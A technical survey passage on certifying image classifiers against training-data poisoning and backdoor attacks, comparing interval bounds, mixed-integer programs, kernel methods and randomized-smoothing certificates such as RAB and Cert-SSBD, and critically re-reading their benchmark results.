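In their last experiment, they fine-tuned the dense layers of PilotNet, a network that predicts steering angles from a car's camera, and bounded the effect of small changes to the recorded angles. PilotNet is fairly large, but as with the retinal scans, the certificate doesn't cover the data used to train the earlier layers.

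### What the box costs for an l2 attack

The theory of abstract gradient training allows an l2 bound on the attacker's changes, but the interval calculation encloses the l2 ball in a box. A change with l2 norm e could alter a single pixel by e, so the box has to allow every pixel to change by up to e at the same time.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of this box are √3,072, or about 55, times farther from the original image than the edge of the ball. If the defender wants to cover any change with an l2 norm of 0.1, such as 25 grey levels in one colour value, the box also contains images in which all 3,072 values have changed by 25 grey levels, with a norm of 5.5. That is a stronger attack than the 16 grey levels per value that Hong and colleagues tested.

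How much this weakens the certificate depends on the network. An l2 change of e can move a first-layer neuron by at most e times the l2 norm of its weights, while a change within the box can move it by up to e times the sum of their absolute values. The second limit is 55 times the first if all the weights are the same size, and about 44 times if they are normally distributed. A defender could calculate the first layer's range directly from the l2 norm, but would still have to use intervals in the later layers.

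The box is even looser when the bound is on the total l2 norm of the change to the training set, as it is in Gaussian-noise certificates. The whole change could fall on any one of the 50,000 training images, so the box must allow every value in the training set to vary by the full amount. Its corners are about 12,400 times as far from the original data as the surface of the l2 ball.

### Exact certification by mixed-integer programming

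Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the boxes between updates by writing the whole of training and testing as one optimization problem. A mixed-integer program has some variables that can take any value and others that must be whole numbers. Here it includes:

- a yes-or-no variable for each training example, which records whether the attacker altered it, with a limit of r on the total;
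- the altered pixels and labels;
- the parameters after every update, and the equations for the gradients that link them;
- a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, example and update, which records whether the neuron was active;
- the final model's prediction for each test example.

The solver searches for the attack that causes the most test errors. Any attack it finds is feasible, so the number of errors it causes is a lower bound on the worst case. The solver also computes an upper bound on the errors any attack could cause, and this bound is a certificate. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact number of errors in the worst case.

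A method is *sound* if everything it certifies is safe, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is safe. All valid certificates are sound, but interval bounds are incomplete because they can fail to certify a safe model. The mixed-integer program is sound and complete if the solver finishes, and its upper bound is still sound if the solver runs out of time.

With a limit of one hour per problem, Sosnin and colleagues tested only linear models:

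| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 80 | 4 | Replace 8 examples |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | Change 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Half-moons | 100 | 9, calculated from 2 | Flip labels |

On the half-moons dataset, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer label flips. This is a modest gain over brute force. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100, few enough for the paper's search procedure to retrain this small model on every one. On the diabetes dataset, the attacker aimed to keep training from converging, and the worst attack made the training loss oscillate.

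On these small datasets, the older incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy. Unlike the usual certified accuracy, the exact method's result is the accuracy under the single poisoned training set that causes the most errors over the whole test set.

This method cannot yet handle larger models. A network with 100 hidden neurons, trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 100, would need ten million binary variables for the neurons alone.

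The published version limits changes to each pixel separately, so an l2 attack again has to be enclosed in a box. The method could also handle a total l2 bound directly, because the program already contains products of variables and would need only one more constraint, that the squared changes add up to at most R². The same is true of MIBP-Cert.

### Wide networks as kernel methods

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid following the updates at all. When a network is extremely wide, the result of training depends on the inputs only through a similarity score for each pair of them, called the neural tangent kernel. With a suitable loss function, the trained network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier whose score for a test input t is

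y₁α₁Q(t, 1) + … + y_mα_mQ(t, m).

Here Q(t, i) is the similarity between t and training example i, yᵢ is that example's label (1 or −1), and αᵢ is a weight learned in training. The weights solve an optimization problem, and a short list of equations and inequalities identifies the solution.

The certificate first bounds how much the attacker can change each similarity. A mixed-integer program then combines these bounds with the conditions on the weights to find the lowest score an attack might produce for the predicted label. If this score is positive, the prediction can't change. The bounds don't loosen as the number of updates grows, because the program describes only the end of training.

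This method handles l2 changes directly. The similarities depend on dot products between inputs, and changing one input by e in l2 norm changes its dot product with another by at most e times the other's l2 norm. If each number in the input could instead change by up to e, the dot product could change by as much as e times the sum of the absolute values of the other input's numbers. The inputs in the main experiments had 384 numbers, so enclosing the l2 ball in a box could have made this bound up to 20 times looser.

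Gosch and colleagues applied the method to graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as scientific papers that cite each other. In two of their tests, only 20 items had labels, ten per class, and the networks had to classify 1,215 others in one test and 4,640 in the other. The method certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change all 20 labeled items. A certificate that allows any change to a limited number of examples cannot cover this attack. Comparison with actual attacks showed that the bounds were tight for small changes and looser for large ones.

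The program has two yes-or-no variables per labeled example, so the method suits tasks with few labels. For MNIST's 60,000 images, it would have 120,000 yes-or-no variables and about 3.6 billion variables in all. The defender must also specify in advance which examples might be poisoned. If nobody has checked any of them, the certificate has to cover an attacker who can change all of them, even if the real attacker controls only a few.

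The guarantee is deterministic for the support vector machine and for an infinitely wide network. For a finite network, it holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses the same kernels to certify against flipped labels, and cites an attack in which flipping a single label reduced a graph network's accuracy by over 17%.

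### Compared with certificates from noise

Like partition aggregation certificates, these certificates have no sampling error, except for those from the kernel method on real networks. They also apply to a single model, so the defender doesn't have to train 1,000 models. Because they use the model's internal workings, they could in principle certify a larger radius than the Gaussian one, which is tight only among certificates that treat the model as a black box.

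The radius from Gaussian noise doesn't depend on how training works, which is a large advantage in practice. It is the same after three updates or a million, and for a linear model or a deep network. Interval bounds, by contrast, get looser with every update and every layer. The MNIST model was linear and had only three updates, so the term "ordinary training" slightly overstates what was done.

The retinal scans show how the two guarantees differ. An interval certificate for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel covers any change to a scan with an l2 norm of up to 0.02, such as a change of about five grey levels in one pixel. Across 500 scans, such changes have a total l2 norm of up to 0.45. A certificate from Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 also covers them if at least 82% of the models vote for the winning label. But the interval certificate also covers a change of five grey levels in every pixel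 of all 500 scans, which has a total norm of about 12.5. That is ten times the largest radius that 1,000 models can certify at that noise level. Intervals are therefore better suited to faint changes spread over the whole image, and noise to changes in a few pixels.

Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with partition aggregation. The defender could calculate how much poison each model in the vote can withstand, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues did for flipped labels. This is difficult because partition aggregation trains each model on few examples, while interval bounds need large batches to dilute the poison.

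## Inputs that get no certificate, and noise fitted to each input

RAB abstains and issues no certificate when the vote on a test image is too close. Qiao and colleagues counted these cases when they ran RAB as a baseline for Cert-SSBD. With 1,000 models, RAB abstained on about 15% of clean CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, 9% at σ = 0.5 and 5% at σ = 1. On MNIST, the share stayed below 0.5%.

Abstentions fell as the noise grew because an abstention means only that the vote was close, and models that have learned little from very noisy data can still agree on a wrong label. The trend reverses when the noise is added to test images. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) broke down the errors of Cohen and colleagues' classifier and found that abstentions rose from 4% at σ = 0.12 to 29% at σ = 1, while wrong answers rose only from 15% to 24%. Some of those abstentions occurred only because the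 radius was calculated with the short formula, where the full one could still have given a certificate.

### Why one noise level does not suit every input

In a simplified example, the training set is a single number, and an attack moves it left or right. For one test image, the label changes only at a point 3 units to one side. For another, it changes 0.6 units away on both sides, so the label is correct only within a narrow interval. The table gives the radius for each image, assuming two labels and exact vote shares, limited only by the ceiling for 1,000 models.

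| σ | Radius, boundary 3 away on one side | Radius, pocket reaching 0.6 each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 2.46 | none, the wrong label wins |

The first image benefits from every increase in noise. The best noise level for the second is about σ = 0.25. At σ = 1, more than half of its noisy copies land outside the pocket, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies it.

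Real image classes show the same pattern. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements of accuracy with noise added to CIFAR-10 test images. As the noise increased from σ = 0.12 to σ = 1, accuracy on cats, the worst class, fell from 67% to 22%. Accuracy on ships was still 68% at σ = 1. Cats seem to lie in small enclosed regions that shrink under noise, and ships in open regions that expand.

Qiao and colleagues looked for such differences under a backdoor attack. They put a one-pixel trigger on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, took 2,000 triggered test images on which the attack worked, and searched for the smallest change that moved each one out of the attacker's class. An l2 change of 0.3 or less was enough for most images, but a considerable number needed much more.

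They then trained RAB on MNIST with σ = 1 and computed the radius of three test images at several noise levels. The first image's radius peaked at about 1.5 with σ = 0.8, the second's peaked at about 1.3 with σ near 0.9, and the third's stayed low throughout. In another experiment they retrained the models at each noise level and tracked the radii of three training images. The first radius kept growing up to σ = 1, the second levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8, and the third shrank until the models misclassified the image.

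The retraining experiment is more informative than the other one, which kept the training noise at σ = 1 and varied only the noise on the test image. A certificate against poisoning depends on the training noise, so the multiplier in the formula should have stayed at 1. With that correction, the first image's peak radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.8 would become about 1.9, and the peaks might occur at other values of σ.

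The distances also need careful interpretation, because they measure how far a test image can move before a trained model changes its label, whereas the certificate concerns how far the *training set* can move. The two are probably related, since the label of a borderline image should be easier to change either way, but no theorem connects them.

### How Cert-SSBD fits the noise

Cert-SSBD gives each image its own noise level. The defender starts from a common level σ₀ and uses stochastic gradient ascent to look for the σ that maximizes the RAB radius, accounting for how the vote shares pA and pB change with σ. At each step, the defender estimates from a few noisy samples whether a slightly larger σ would raise the radius, then moves σ a little in the better direction. To keep these estimates stable, the defender draws noise with standard deviation 1 and multiplies it by σ, so the random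 draws do not depend on σ.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a noise level σᵢ to every training image, starting from σ₀.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the training set, scaled by σᵢ for image i, and train a model on the result. Repeat for 1,000 models, or 200 for ImageNette.
3. Derive a standard noise vector for each model from a hash of its weights, as in RAB.
4. Fit a noise level σₓ to the test image x, scale each model's stored vector by σₓ, add it to x, and count the votes.
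5. Compute the radius with RAB's formula, putting σₓ in place of σ.
6. Compare the result with a store of earlier test images, their labels and their certified regions.

Fitting the noise for 100 steps takes about 0.01 seconds per MNIST image and 0.05 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. This is too fast for the defender to be retraining models during fitting, so the vote shares that guide the search presumably come from existing models.

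In the store from step 6, the certified region of a test image is a ball centered on that image, with radius equal to the certified radius. If a new ball overlaps no stored ball with a different label, the defender adds it. If it does overlap one, and the new image lies inside that older ball, the image takes the older label and its region shrinks to the part inside the older ball. If the image lies outside the older ball, it keeps its label and its region shrinks until the overlap is gone.

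Qiao and colleagues report higher scores than RAB on nearly every benchmark they tried. Whether those scores are certificates depends on the proof.

### Three noise levels in one proof

The theorem behind Cert-SSBD uses one noise level, σₓ, for both the test image and the entire training set. Taken literally, this would require a new ensemble of 1,000 models for every test image. The algorithm instead trains one ensemble, in which each training image has its own noise level σᵢ, and uses σₓ only on the test image. The lemma in the appendix allows a different level for each training image, but the proof writes the likelihood ratio with σₓ throughout.

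If the levels σᵢ were fixed in advance, this would be easy to repair. Dividing every training image by its own noise level turns all the noise into standard noise, and the usual theorem then covers every attack with

√(‖Δ₁‖²/σ₁² + … + ‖Δₙ‖²/σₙ²) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Changes to images with less noise count for more. With 90% of the votes, the right-hand side is 1.28. If an attacker alters only one image, the condition holds when the change has a norm below 0.30 for an image with σᵢ = 0.236, or below 0.40 for one with σᵢ = 0.311. A single radius for all attacks has to use the smallest σᵢ in the training set. The condition does not depend on σₓ.

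The published settings suggest that this matters. Qiao and colleagues took one step of gradient ascent for the training images, with a step size of 0.0001, and 100 steps for the test images. In their examples, which start from σ₀ = 0.25, the fitted levels were 0.236, 0.248, 0.299 and 0.311. If 100 steps move σ by at most 0.06, one step should move it by less than 0.001, so the training noise would have stayed almost exactly at σ₀. A test image with σₓ = 0.311 and 90% of the votes would then get a reported radius of 0.40, although the training noise supports only 0.32. Where σₓ was below σ₀, the reported radius would be too small.

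This is an inference from the settings, and an ablation with 200 models counts against it. Replacing 50 of the models with ones trained on fixed noise lowered the scores significantly, which is hard to explain if the fitted training noise was nearly the same as the fixed noise.

A second problem would remain even with the right σᵢ in the formula. The theorem requires the same noise for the poisoned and the clean training set, but the defender fits the noise to data that may be poisoned. The clean data would have given different values of σᵢ for the altered images, and also for all the others, because the models that guide the search would have been different. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they describe an adaptive attack that influences the fitted noise through the trained model.

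That attack poisons training images close to borderline test images to try to shrink the test images' radii. It did not lower the scores much, and some rose. This is mildly reassuring about the votes, but the attack used the same triggers as before and only put them on different images. It was not designed to exploit the change in the noise, and even if it had been, its failure would not fill the gap in the proof.

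### What happens when the noise depends on the data

Súkeník and colleagues worked out how serious this gap is for noise on test images. Suppose an image x₀ gets noise σ₀ and a nearby image x₁ gets noise σ₁. In the guessing game used to derive the Gaussian radius, the best guesser could use only the direction of the attack. When the noise levels differ, the guesser can also use the length of the noise vector.

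A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Noise with σ = 0.5 on such an image has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 between draws. Noise with σ = 0.475 has a length of about 26.3. The lengths alone distinguish the two about 97% of the time, even if x₀ and x₁ are the same image. The standard formula does not account for this difference in length, so its radius is not justified when σ changes from one input to the next.

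The clue gets stronger with dimension because the length grows with the square root of the number of pixels while its variation stays the same. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ₁ can fall below σ₀ before certification becomes impossible at any distance, including zero:

| Vote share of A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (256 × 256 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
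| 99.9% | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

These are necessary conditions. To certify a useful radius, the two noise levels have to be closer still.

Noise fitted to each input can still give a valid certificate if the noise level changes slowly. The defender chooses a function σ(x) that can change by a factor of at most exp(ra) over a distance a, where r is a small constant. For each distance, the defender only needs to check the largest and smallest noise levels the function could have reached, and the certified radius ends where one of the two checks fails. For the same noise level σ₀ at the input and the same votes, this radius is never larger than the one for constant noise, so any gain has to come from giving some inputs a higher σ₀.

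Súkeník and colleagues tested this with r = 0.01 and 0.02, which let the noise change by about 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. The varying noise certified more than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because inputs far from other data got a higher ceiling, but it generally did worse at σ = 0.5. Clean accuracy did not change significantly. As images get larger, r has to shrink in proportion to the number of pixels. On ImageNet, the calculation was too numerically unstable to use.

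In the poisoning setting, the noise is added to the whole training set, which for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images has about 154 million numbers. With that dimension and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, the bound from Súkeník and colleagues gives a tolerance of 0.018%. If the clean data would have led to noise levels that were all lower by more than that, no certificate is possible from the votes alone. The training step in Cert-SSBD is tiny, but a shift of 0.0001 from σ₀ = 0.25 is 0.04%, more than twice the tolerance. Súkeník and colleagues did not make this calculation, and poisoning a few images may well change the fitted levels by less than the tolerance. But a certificate would need a proven limit on that change, and Cert-SSBD doesn't provide one.

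### Does the store of regions help?

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, had used the same types of search and memory to defend against small changes to test images. They raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 by 5.4 points without retraining any network. They recognized that fitting the noise to each image breaks the standard guarantee, because an attacker's image inside a certified ball would get its own σ and perhaps a different label.

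In that setting the memory does address the problem, though bluntly. Once the defender has certified an image as a 1, it enforces the guarantee by labeling any later image inside that image's ball a 1 too, regardless of the votes.

The drawback is that answers depend on the order of the queries. Suppose image P would be classified as a 1 with radius 0.5, image Q would be classified as a 7 with radius 0.4, and they are 0.3 apart. Both are classified as 1 if P arrives first and as 7 if Q does. Súkeník and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier method with stored regions, and extended it to the method of Alfarra and colleagues. An attacker could choose the order that suits the attack. The defender could also never clear the memory, because attackers could then target predictions from the previous session. A face-recognition camera at the door of a secure building, for example, would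 have to keep the same store through every restart for its whole working life. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) likewise describes such additions as sacrificing performance for soundness.

The store does not address robustness to poisoning. Cert-SSBD's radius limits the change to the training set, a vector of many millions of numbers, but the stored balls surround individual test images. The theorem holds the test image fixed, so two overlapping balls with different labels do not contradict it. Even if no balls overlap, a clean training set might have produced different labels, because every entry in the store comes from the one training set the defender has. The step removes conflicts between test images already seen, but leaves the difference in noise between clean and poisoned data unchanged.

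It could also do harm. For example, the poisoned models might label a 1 with a trigger of norm 0.1 as a 7, with a radius of 0.5. If this image arrives first, the same 1 without the trigger lies inside its ball and is also labeled 7. If the clean image arrives first, the store would correct the label of the triggered one. The published pseudocode also has a smaller flaw. It stores a new region as soon as it finds an overlapping region with the *same* label, without checking whether another region conflicts.

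Qiao and colleagues report that they never observed any conflicts. They argue that images are far apart in high dimension and the fitted noise stays moderate, so the balls are small compared with the distances between images. They present the store as a safeguard for rare cases such as near-duplicates and mislabelled images. They also argue that the store can't create false certificates, because it only shrinks regions and any part of a valid region is valid.

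The second argument assumes that the region was valid before it shrank, which is the point in dispute. The first probably holds for a set of ordinary test images, but an attacker deliberately makes an image close to another one. In their own MNIST tests, the classifier labelled almost all clean images correctly but only about 46% of those with a trigger of norm 0.1. Many clean images must therefore have had a triggered copy with a different label well inside their certified ball. Presumably the clean and triggered images went through separate stores. Alfarra and colleagues also never found a conflict in their experiments, so the radii they reported were those of the standard formula.

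Some safer ways to vary the noise follow from the theorem for fixed noise. The defender can set σᵢ by something the attacker can't influence, such as who supplied the image, and use the weighted condition above. Images that the attacker certainly can't alter need no noise. The noise on the test image can vary freely as long as each model's level is chosen without using the other models or the original training data, because that choice is then part of the function that receives the noisy training set. The defender would still have to calculate the radius from the training noise.

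### One input or the whole test set

Certified accuracy counts every input without a certificate as lost, although the attack that flips one image may leave another alone.

Suppose ten models, each trained on its own part of the data, classify two images of 1s, and ties go to the lower label. On the first image, models one to five vote "1" and the others vote "7". On the second image, the votes are reversed. Both votes tie 5–5, so the ensemble correctly labels both images 1. One inserted training example can corrupt one model. If it corrupts one of the first five, the first image's label changes to 7, but the second image's label stays the same because that model already voted "7" on it. Corrupting one of the other five changes only the second image's label. Neither image has a certificate, so certified accuracy is 0%, yet no single insertion can reduce accuracy on the pair below 50%.

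A certificate for the pair as a whole is called a collective certificate. In their work on finite aggregation, Wang and colleagues measured the difference it makes against an attacker who inserts or deletes one example. For plain partition aggregation with 50 parts on CIFAR-10, the attacker could perhaps flip any one of 230 correct predictions, from a total of 10,000 predictions, but no more than 136 at once. With finite aggregation and 32 times as many models, these numbers fell to 152 and 110. On MNIST there was no measurable difference.

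This calculation is simple for one change. The defender takes each of the 50 models in turn, assumes the attacker controls it, and counts how many predictions could change. With ten changes, there are about ten billion sets of models to try.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, hand this search to an integer-programming solver. Each model gets a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker controls it, and the number of controlled models can't exceed what the attacker's budget allows. A controlled model takes its vote away from the current winner, if it had voted for it, and gives it to a rival. The solver looks for the choice that changes the most predictions at once. (For ordinary bagging, where one example can be in many subsamples, the variables describe the training examples instead.)

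An exact solution can take too long for a large test set, so Chen and colleagues also split the test set into groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. This lets the attacker poison the training data differently for each group, so the bound is looser but still valid. With one image per group, the method reduces to the usual single-input count.

The table shows how many of 10,000 predictions an attacker might change when each example goes to only one model. Bank and Electricity are tabular datasets with two classes, and FMNIST contains small pictures of clothing. The last column is exact for Bank and Electricity and an upper bound for the others.

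| Data | Models | Insertions or deletions | Counted one input at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 142 | 85 |
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 401 | 282 |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |
| FMNIST | 50 | 10 | 1,329 | 1,113 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 |

On CIFAR-10 with ten changes, the guaranteed accuracy rises from 47% to 51%. Part of the gain comes from splitting the test set. When the solver ran on all 10,000 images together, with a limit of two seconds per image, it ran out of time and guaranteed only 48%.

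On the Bank data, the collective count was 30% lower than the single-input count when the attacker could make one change, but only 5% lower when the attacker could make five. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget gives the attacker many more combinations of changes to choose from, so one of them is likely to break most of the fragile predictions at once. The usual certified accuracy is therefore only moderately pessimistic in these tests, and it is least pessimistic for the stronger attacks.

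The appropriate count depends on what the defender has to lose. A spam filter's owner mostly cares about the total number of errors, so the collective figure is the better guide. A collective certificate is no help with a single loan decision, because it doesn't identify which predictions are safe. It also covers only the test set used to calculate it.

None of these collective bounds applies to Gaussian noise and total l2 norm. The tightness proof for the RAB radius suggests that vote shares alone would not be enough to derive one. The worst-case training procedure in that proof could apply its test to every test image at once, with a separate threshold for each, so a single attack could flip the prediction on every image whose radius it exceeds. A defender would need the full record of how each model voted on each image, which the bounds for bagging use, to do better than counting inputs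 one at a time.

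## Reading results on backdoored benchmarks

Certified accuracy on a backdoored dataset is hard to interpret on its own. The same percentage can come from an ensemble that resists a strong attack, from one facing an attack that never worked, or from one that always answers with the attacker's label. These questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. How large was the attack in total? Multiply the norm of one trigger by the square root of the number of training images that carried it. The certificate covers the attack only if the result is below the certified radius.
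2. What is the largest radius the experiment could have produced? This ceiling is the radius for a unanimous vote.
3. Which test images did the researchers score: clean ones, triggered ones, or only those on which the attack worked?
4. What would a useless classifier score on the same images? One that always gives the attacker's label is right whenever that label happens to be true.
5. How often did the attack succeed without the defence?
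6. Does each row of results describe one classifier? Some tables give the best of several noise levels at every radius, but a defender has to pick one level in advance.

### RAB's two sets of results

The current version of the RAB benchmark, published by Weber and colleagues in 2023, uses one-pixel, four-pixel and blended triggers, each with a norm of 0.1. The models are fine-tuned on 0.1% of MNIST or CIFAR-10, or 1% of ImageNette. The benchmark counts only triggered test images that fooled an ordinary model, so the ordinary model's accuracy is 0% by construction.

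On these images, RAB had a certified accuracy of about 23 to 24% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 9 to 16% on ImageNette. Its measured accuracy, the share of images it labelled correctly under the actual attack, was 30 to 43%.

Weber and colleagues also ran three detection defences, which look for signs of poisoning in a network's internal representation of each image. These defences provide no certificate, so only RAB's measured accuracy can be compared with theirs. RAB was more accurate when the classifier was K-nearest-neighbour, but the comparison was hardly fair, because such a classifier has no internal representation and the detection defences had to use its output instead.

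Weber and colleagues do not give the share of poisoned images for these results. Qiao and colleagues, who say they followed the same setup, poisoned 10% of MNIST and 5% each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. If Weber and colleagues used those rates in fine-tuning, the trigger was on about six of 60 MNIST images, two or three of 50 CIFAR-10 images, and five of about 95 ImageNette images. The total norms would then be about 0.24, 0.16 and 0.22. A unanimous vote certifies total norms up to 1.23, 0.49 and 0.37 in these experiments, so all three attacks would have been small enough to certify.

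It is less clear whether the reported percentages refer to certificates of that size. RAB's algorithm divides the radius by √r before comparing it with the trigger, while the paper's definition of certified accuracy uses the total radius. An image with a total radius of 0.15 would pass a threshold of 0.1 under that definition, but its certificate would not cover six triggers of norm 0.1 each.

The first version of the paper, from 2020, reported much higher scores. Each of its tasks had only two classes, such as the digits 0 and 1, and the models trained on all the images of both classes. The table shows certified accuracy for a one-pixel trigger of norm 0.1 on 2% of the training images.

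| Dataset | σ | Accuracy without a certificate | Certified at 0.2 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 83.5% | 69.1% | 29.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 79.7% | 71.7% | 55.9% | – | – |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 90.9% | 81.1% | 22.8% | – | – |
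| ImageNet | 1 | 81.3% | 74.2% | 58.5% | – | – |

The theorem is the same in both versions. The scores fell because the later benchmark uses models that learn from a few dozen images and excludes every test image on which the attack failed. Both sets of numbers are correct, and the difference between 99% and 23% does not mean that someone broke the defence.

The first version lists 12,665 training images for the digits 0 and 1. A trigger of norm 0.1 on 2% of them has a total norm of 1.6, so the radius of 2 in the second row covers the attack. A stronger attack in the same experiments put a trigger of norm 1 on 10% of the images, for a total norm of about 36, and every certified radius was far smaller.

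The first version also reports a *certified rate*, the share of images with a certified radius above a given size, whether or not the predicted label is right. On CIFAR-10, with the stronger one-pixel attack and σ = 1, the certified rate at radius 0.05 was 79% and the certified accuracy was 63%, so 16% of images had a certificate for a wrong label. This share is worth checking for any deployment, because nobody can tell in use which certificates are for wrong labels.

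### Cert-SSBD against RAB

Qiao and colleagues used triggers of the same norm and computed scores on whole test sets, both clean and triggered. Their *all-to-one* attack is meant to make the model give every triggered image the same label ("0" on MNIST), while the *all-to-all* attack is meant to shift each label to the next one. The table gives their scores, in percent, for the one-pixel trigger, with RAB first and Cert-SSBD second.

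| Test images | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean, all-to-one | 100 / 99.95 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 99.1 / 99.3 | 55.8 / 86.5 |
| MNIST, triggered, all-to-one | 46.4 / 46.3 | 46.1 / 46.2 | 45.9 / 46.0 | 42.5 / 45.2 |
| MNIST, triggered, all-to-all | 0.2 / 46.3 | 0.1 / 46.2 | 0.1 / 45.9 | 0 / 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, clean, all-to-one | 87.8 / 86.6 | 56.7 / 60.8 | 16.6 / 26.1 | 0 / 1.5 |
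| CIFAR-10, triggered, all-to-one | 48.3 / 52.7 | 30.4 / 34.7 | 8.4 / 3.5 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, triggered, all-to-all | 12.6 / 51.6 | 0 / 26.3 | 0 / 1.8 | 0 / 0 |
| ImageNette, clean, all-to-one | 94.6 / 95.2 | 52.6 / 72.5 | 14.6 / 32.1 | 0 / 5.1 |
| ImageNette, triggered, all-to-one | 48.4 / 48.7 | 30.3 / 38.1 | 8.2 / 16.6 | 0 / 3.4 |
| ImageNette, triggered, all-to-all | 7.8 / 52.7 | 1.7 / 38.2 | 0 / 22.5 | 0 / 4.3 |

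Each score is the best over several noise levels. Even with scores chosen this way, certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, but it does in a few rows of the full results. For the blended all-to-all attack on ImageNette, Cert-SSBD's certified accuracy goes from 42.5% at radius 0.5 to 52.3% at radius 0.75. These increases are probably copying errors, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

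The radii are total norms, since the theorem bounds the square root of the summed squared changes and the formula has no √r. Whether the attacks fall inside them depends on the number of training images, which the paper does not state but which can be roughly estimated from the running times. Fitting the noise for the CIFAR-10 training set took 8.95 minutes at about 0.05 seconds per image, or about 10,700 images. The same calculation gives about 15,000 for MNIST and 9,500 for ImageNette. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST estimates are close to the sizes of the two-class sets in the first version of RAB, which had 10,000 and 12,665 images.

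With those sizes, the attack put the trigger on about 1,270 MNIST images, for a total norm of 3.6. It put the trigger on about 500 images in CIFAR-10 and about 475 in ImageNette, for a total norm of 2.2 in each. All the scores are zero by radius 2, so none of the certificates included in them would cover the attack in the test. If Qiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned on a few dozen images, as Weber and colleagues did, the attacks would be well inside the radii.

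The ceiling on the radius also explains part of Cert-SSBD's lead. For σ = 1, RAB's scores fall to zero between 1.5 and 1.75 on MNIST and between 1 and 1.25 on ImageNette. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows radii of up to 2.46 and 1.83. The first version of RAB used Hoeffding's inequality, a looser bound, which subtracts

√( ln(1/α) / 2N )

from A's vote share and adds it to B's. With α = 0.001 this is 0.059 for 1,000 models and 0.131 for 200, so the largest radii are 1.57 and 1.12. RAB's scores end where this bound predicts.

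Cert-SSBD still has positive scores at a radius of 1.75 on MNIST and 1.5 on ImageNette. With Hoeffding's bound, those scores would require test noise of at least 1.12 and 1.34 respectively, but Qiao and colleagues describe the fitted levels as no higher than 1. Either their method used a tighter confidence bound than the RAB baseline, or the fitted noise exceeded 1. In the first case, the tighter bound would have helped RAB just as much. In the second, the higher noise on the test image does not enlarge the radius that the training noise supports, as the earlier examination of their proof found.

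### The score of 46.3% on MNIST

In the all-to-one tests on MNIST, the triggered images have almost the same score for all three standard triggers and every defense method. The score starts at about 46.3% and hardly changes until the radius reaches 1.5.

The paper doesn't give the number of classes, but the task was very probably binary, as in the first version of RAB. MNIST has 2,115 test images of the digits 0 and 1, of which 980 are 0s, and the score of 46.34% is 980/2,115. The other MNIST scores fit the same total. For example, 46.29% is 979 images and 46.24% is 978, while the abstention rates, from 0.05% to 0.47%, correspond to between one and ten images. On CIFAR-10, nearly all scores are multiples of 0.05%, as they would be with 2,000 test images, or two classes of 1,000.

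In a binary task with "0" as the target, 46.34% is exactly the score of a classifier that answers "0" for every triggered image, since it gets the 980 real 0s right and all 1,135 triggered 1s wrong. On this reading, the backdoor succeeded completely, and the "certified accuracy" comes only from the 0s, which needed no protection because their correct label is already the target.

There is a difficulty with this reading, though. The ensemble adds noise to the test image as well, and that noise limits what a faint trigger can do. RAB certified 97.7% of the clean images at radius 1.25, which is possible only with σ = 1 and at least 89% of the votes. Moving a test image by 0.1 under that much noise can lower the share from 89% to no less than 87%. The triggered copies should therefore get the same labels as the clean images, and at least 97% of them should be right. (This assumes that the same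 models produced both scores and that the trigger really had a norm of 0.1.)

A second reading avoids the contradiction. The ensemble may have labelled nearly all triggered images correctly, while the evaluation compared its answers with the attacker's label instead of the true one. The 980 real 0s would then match the target "0" and the 1s would not, so the score would again be 46.34%.

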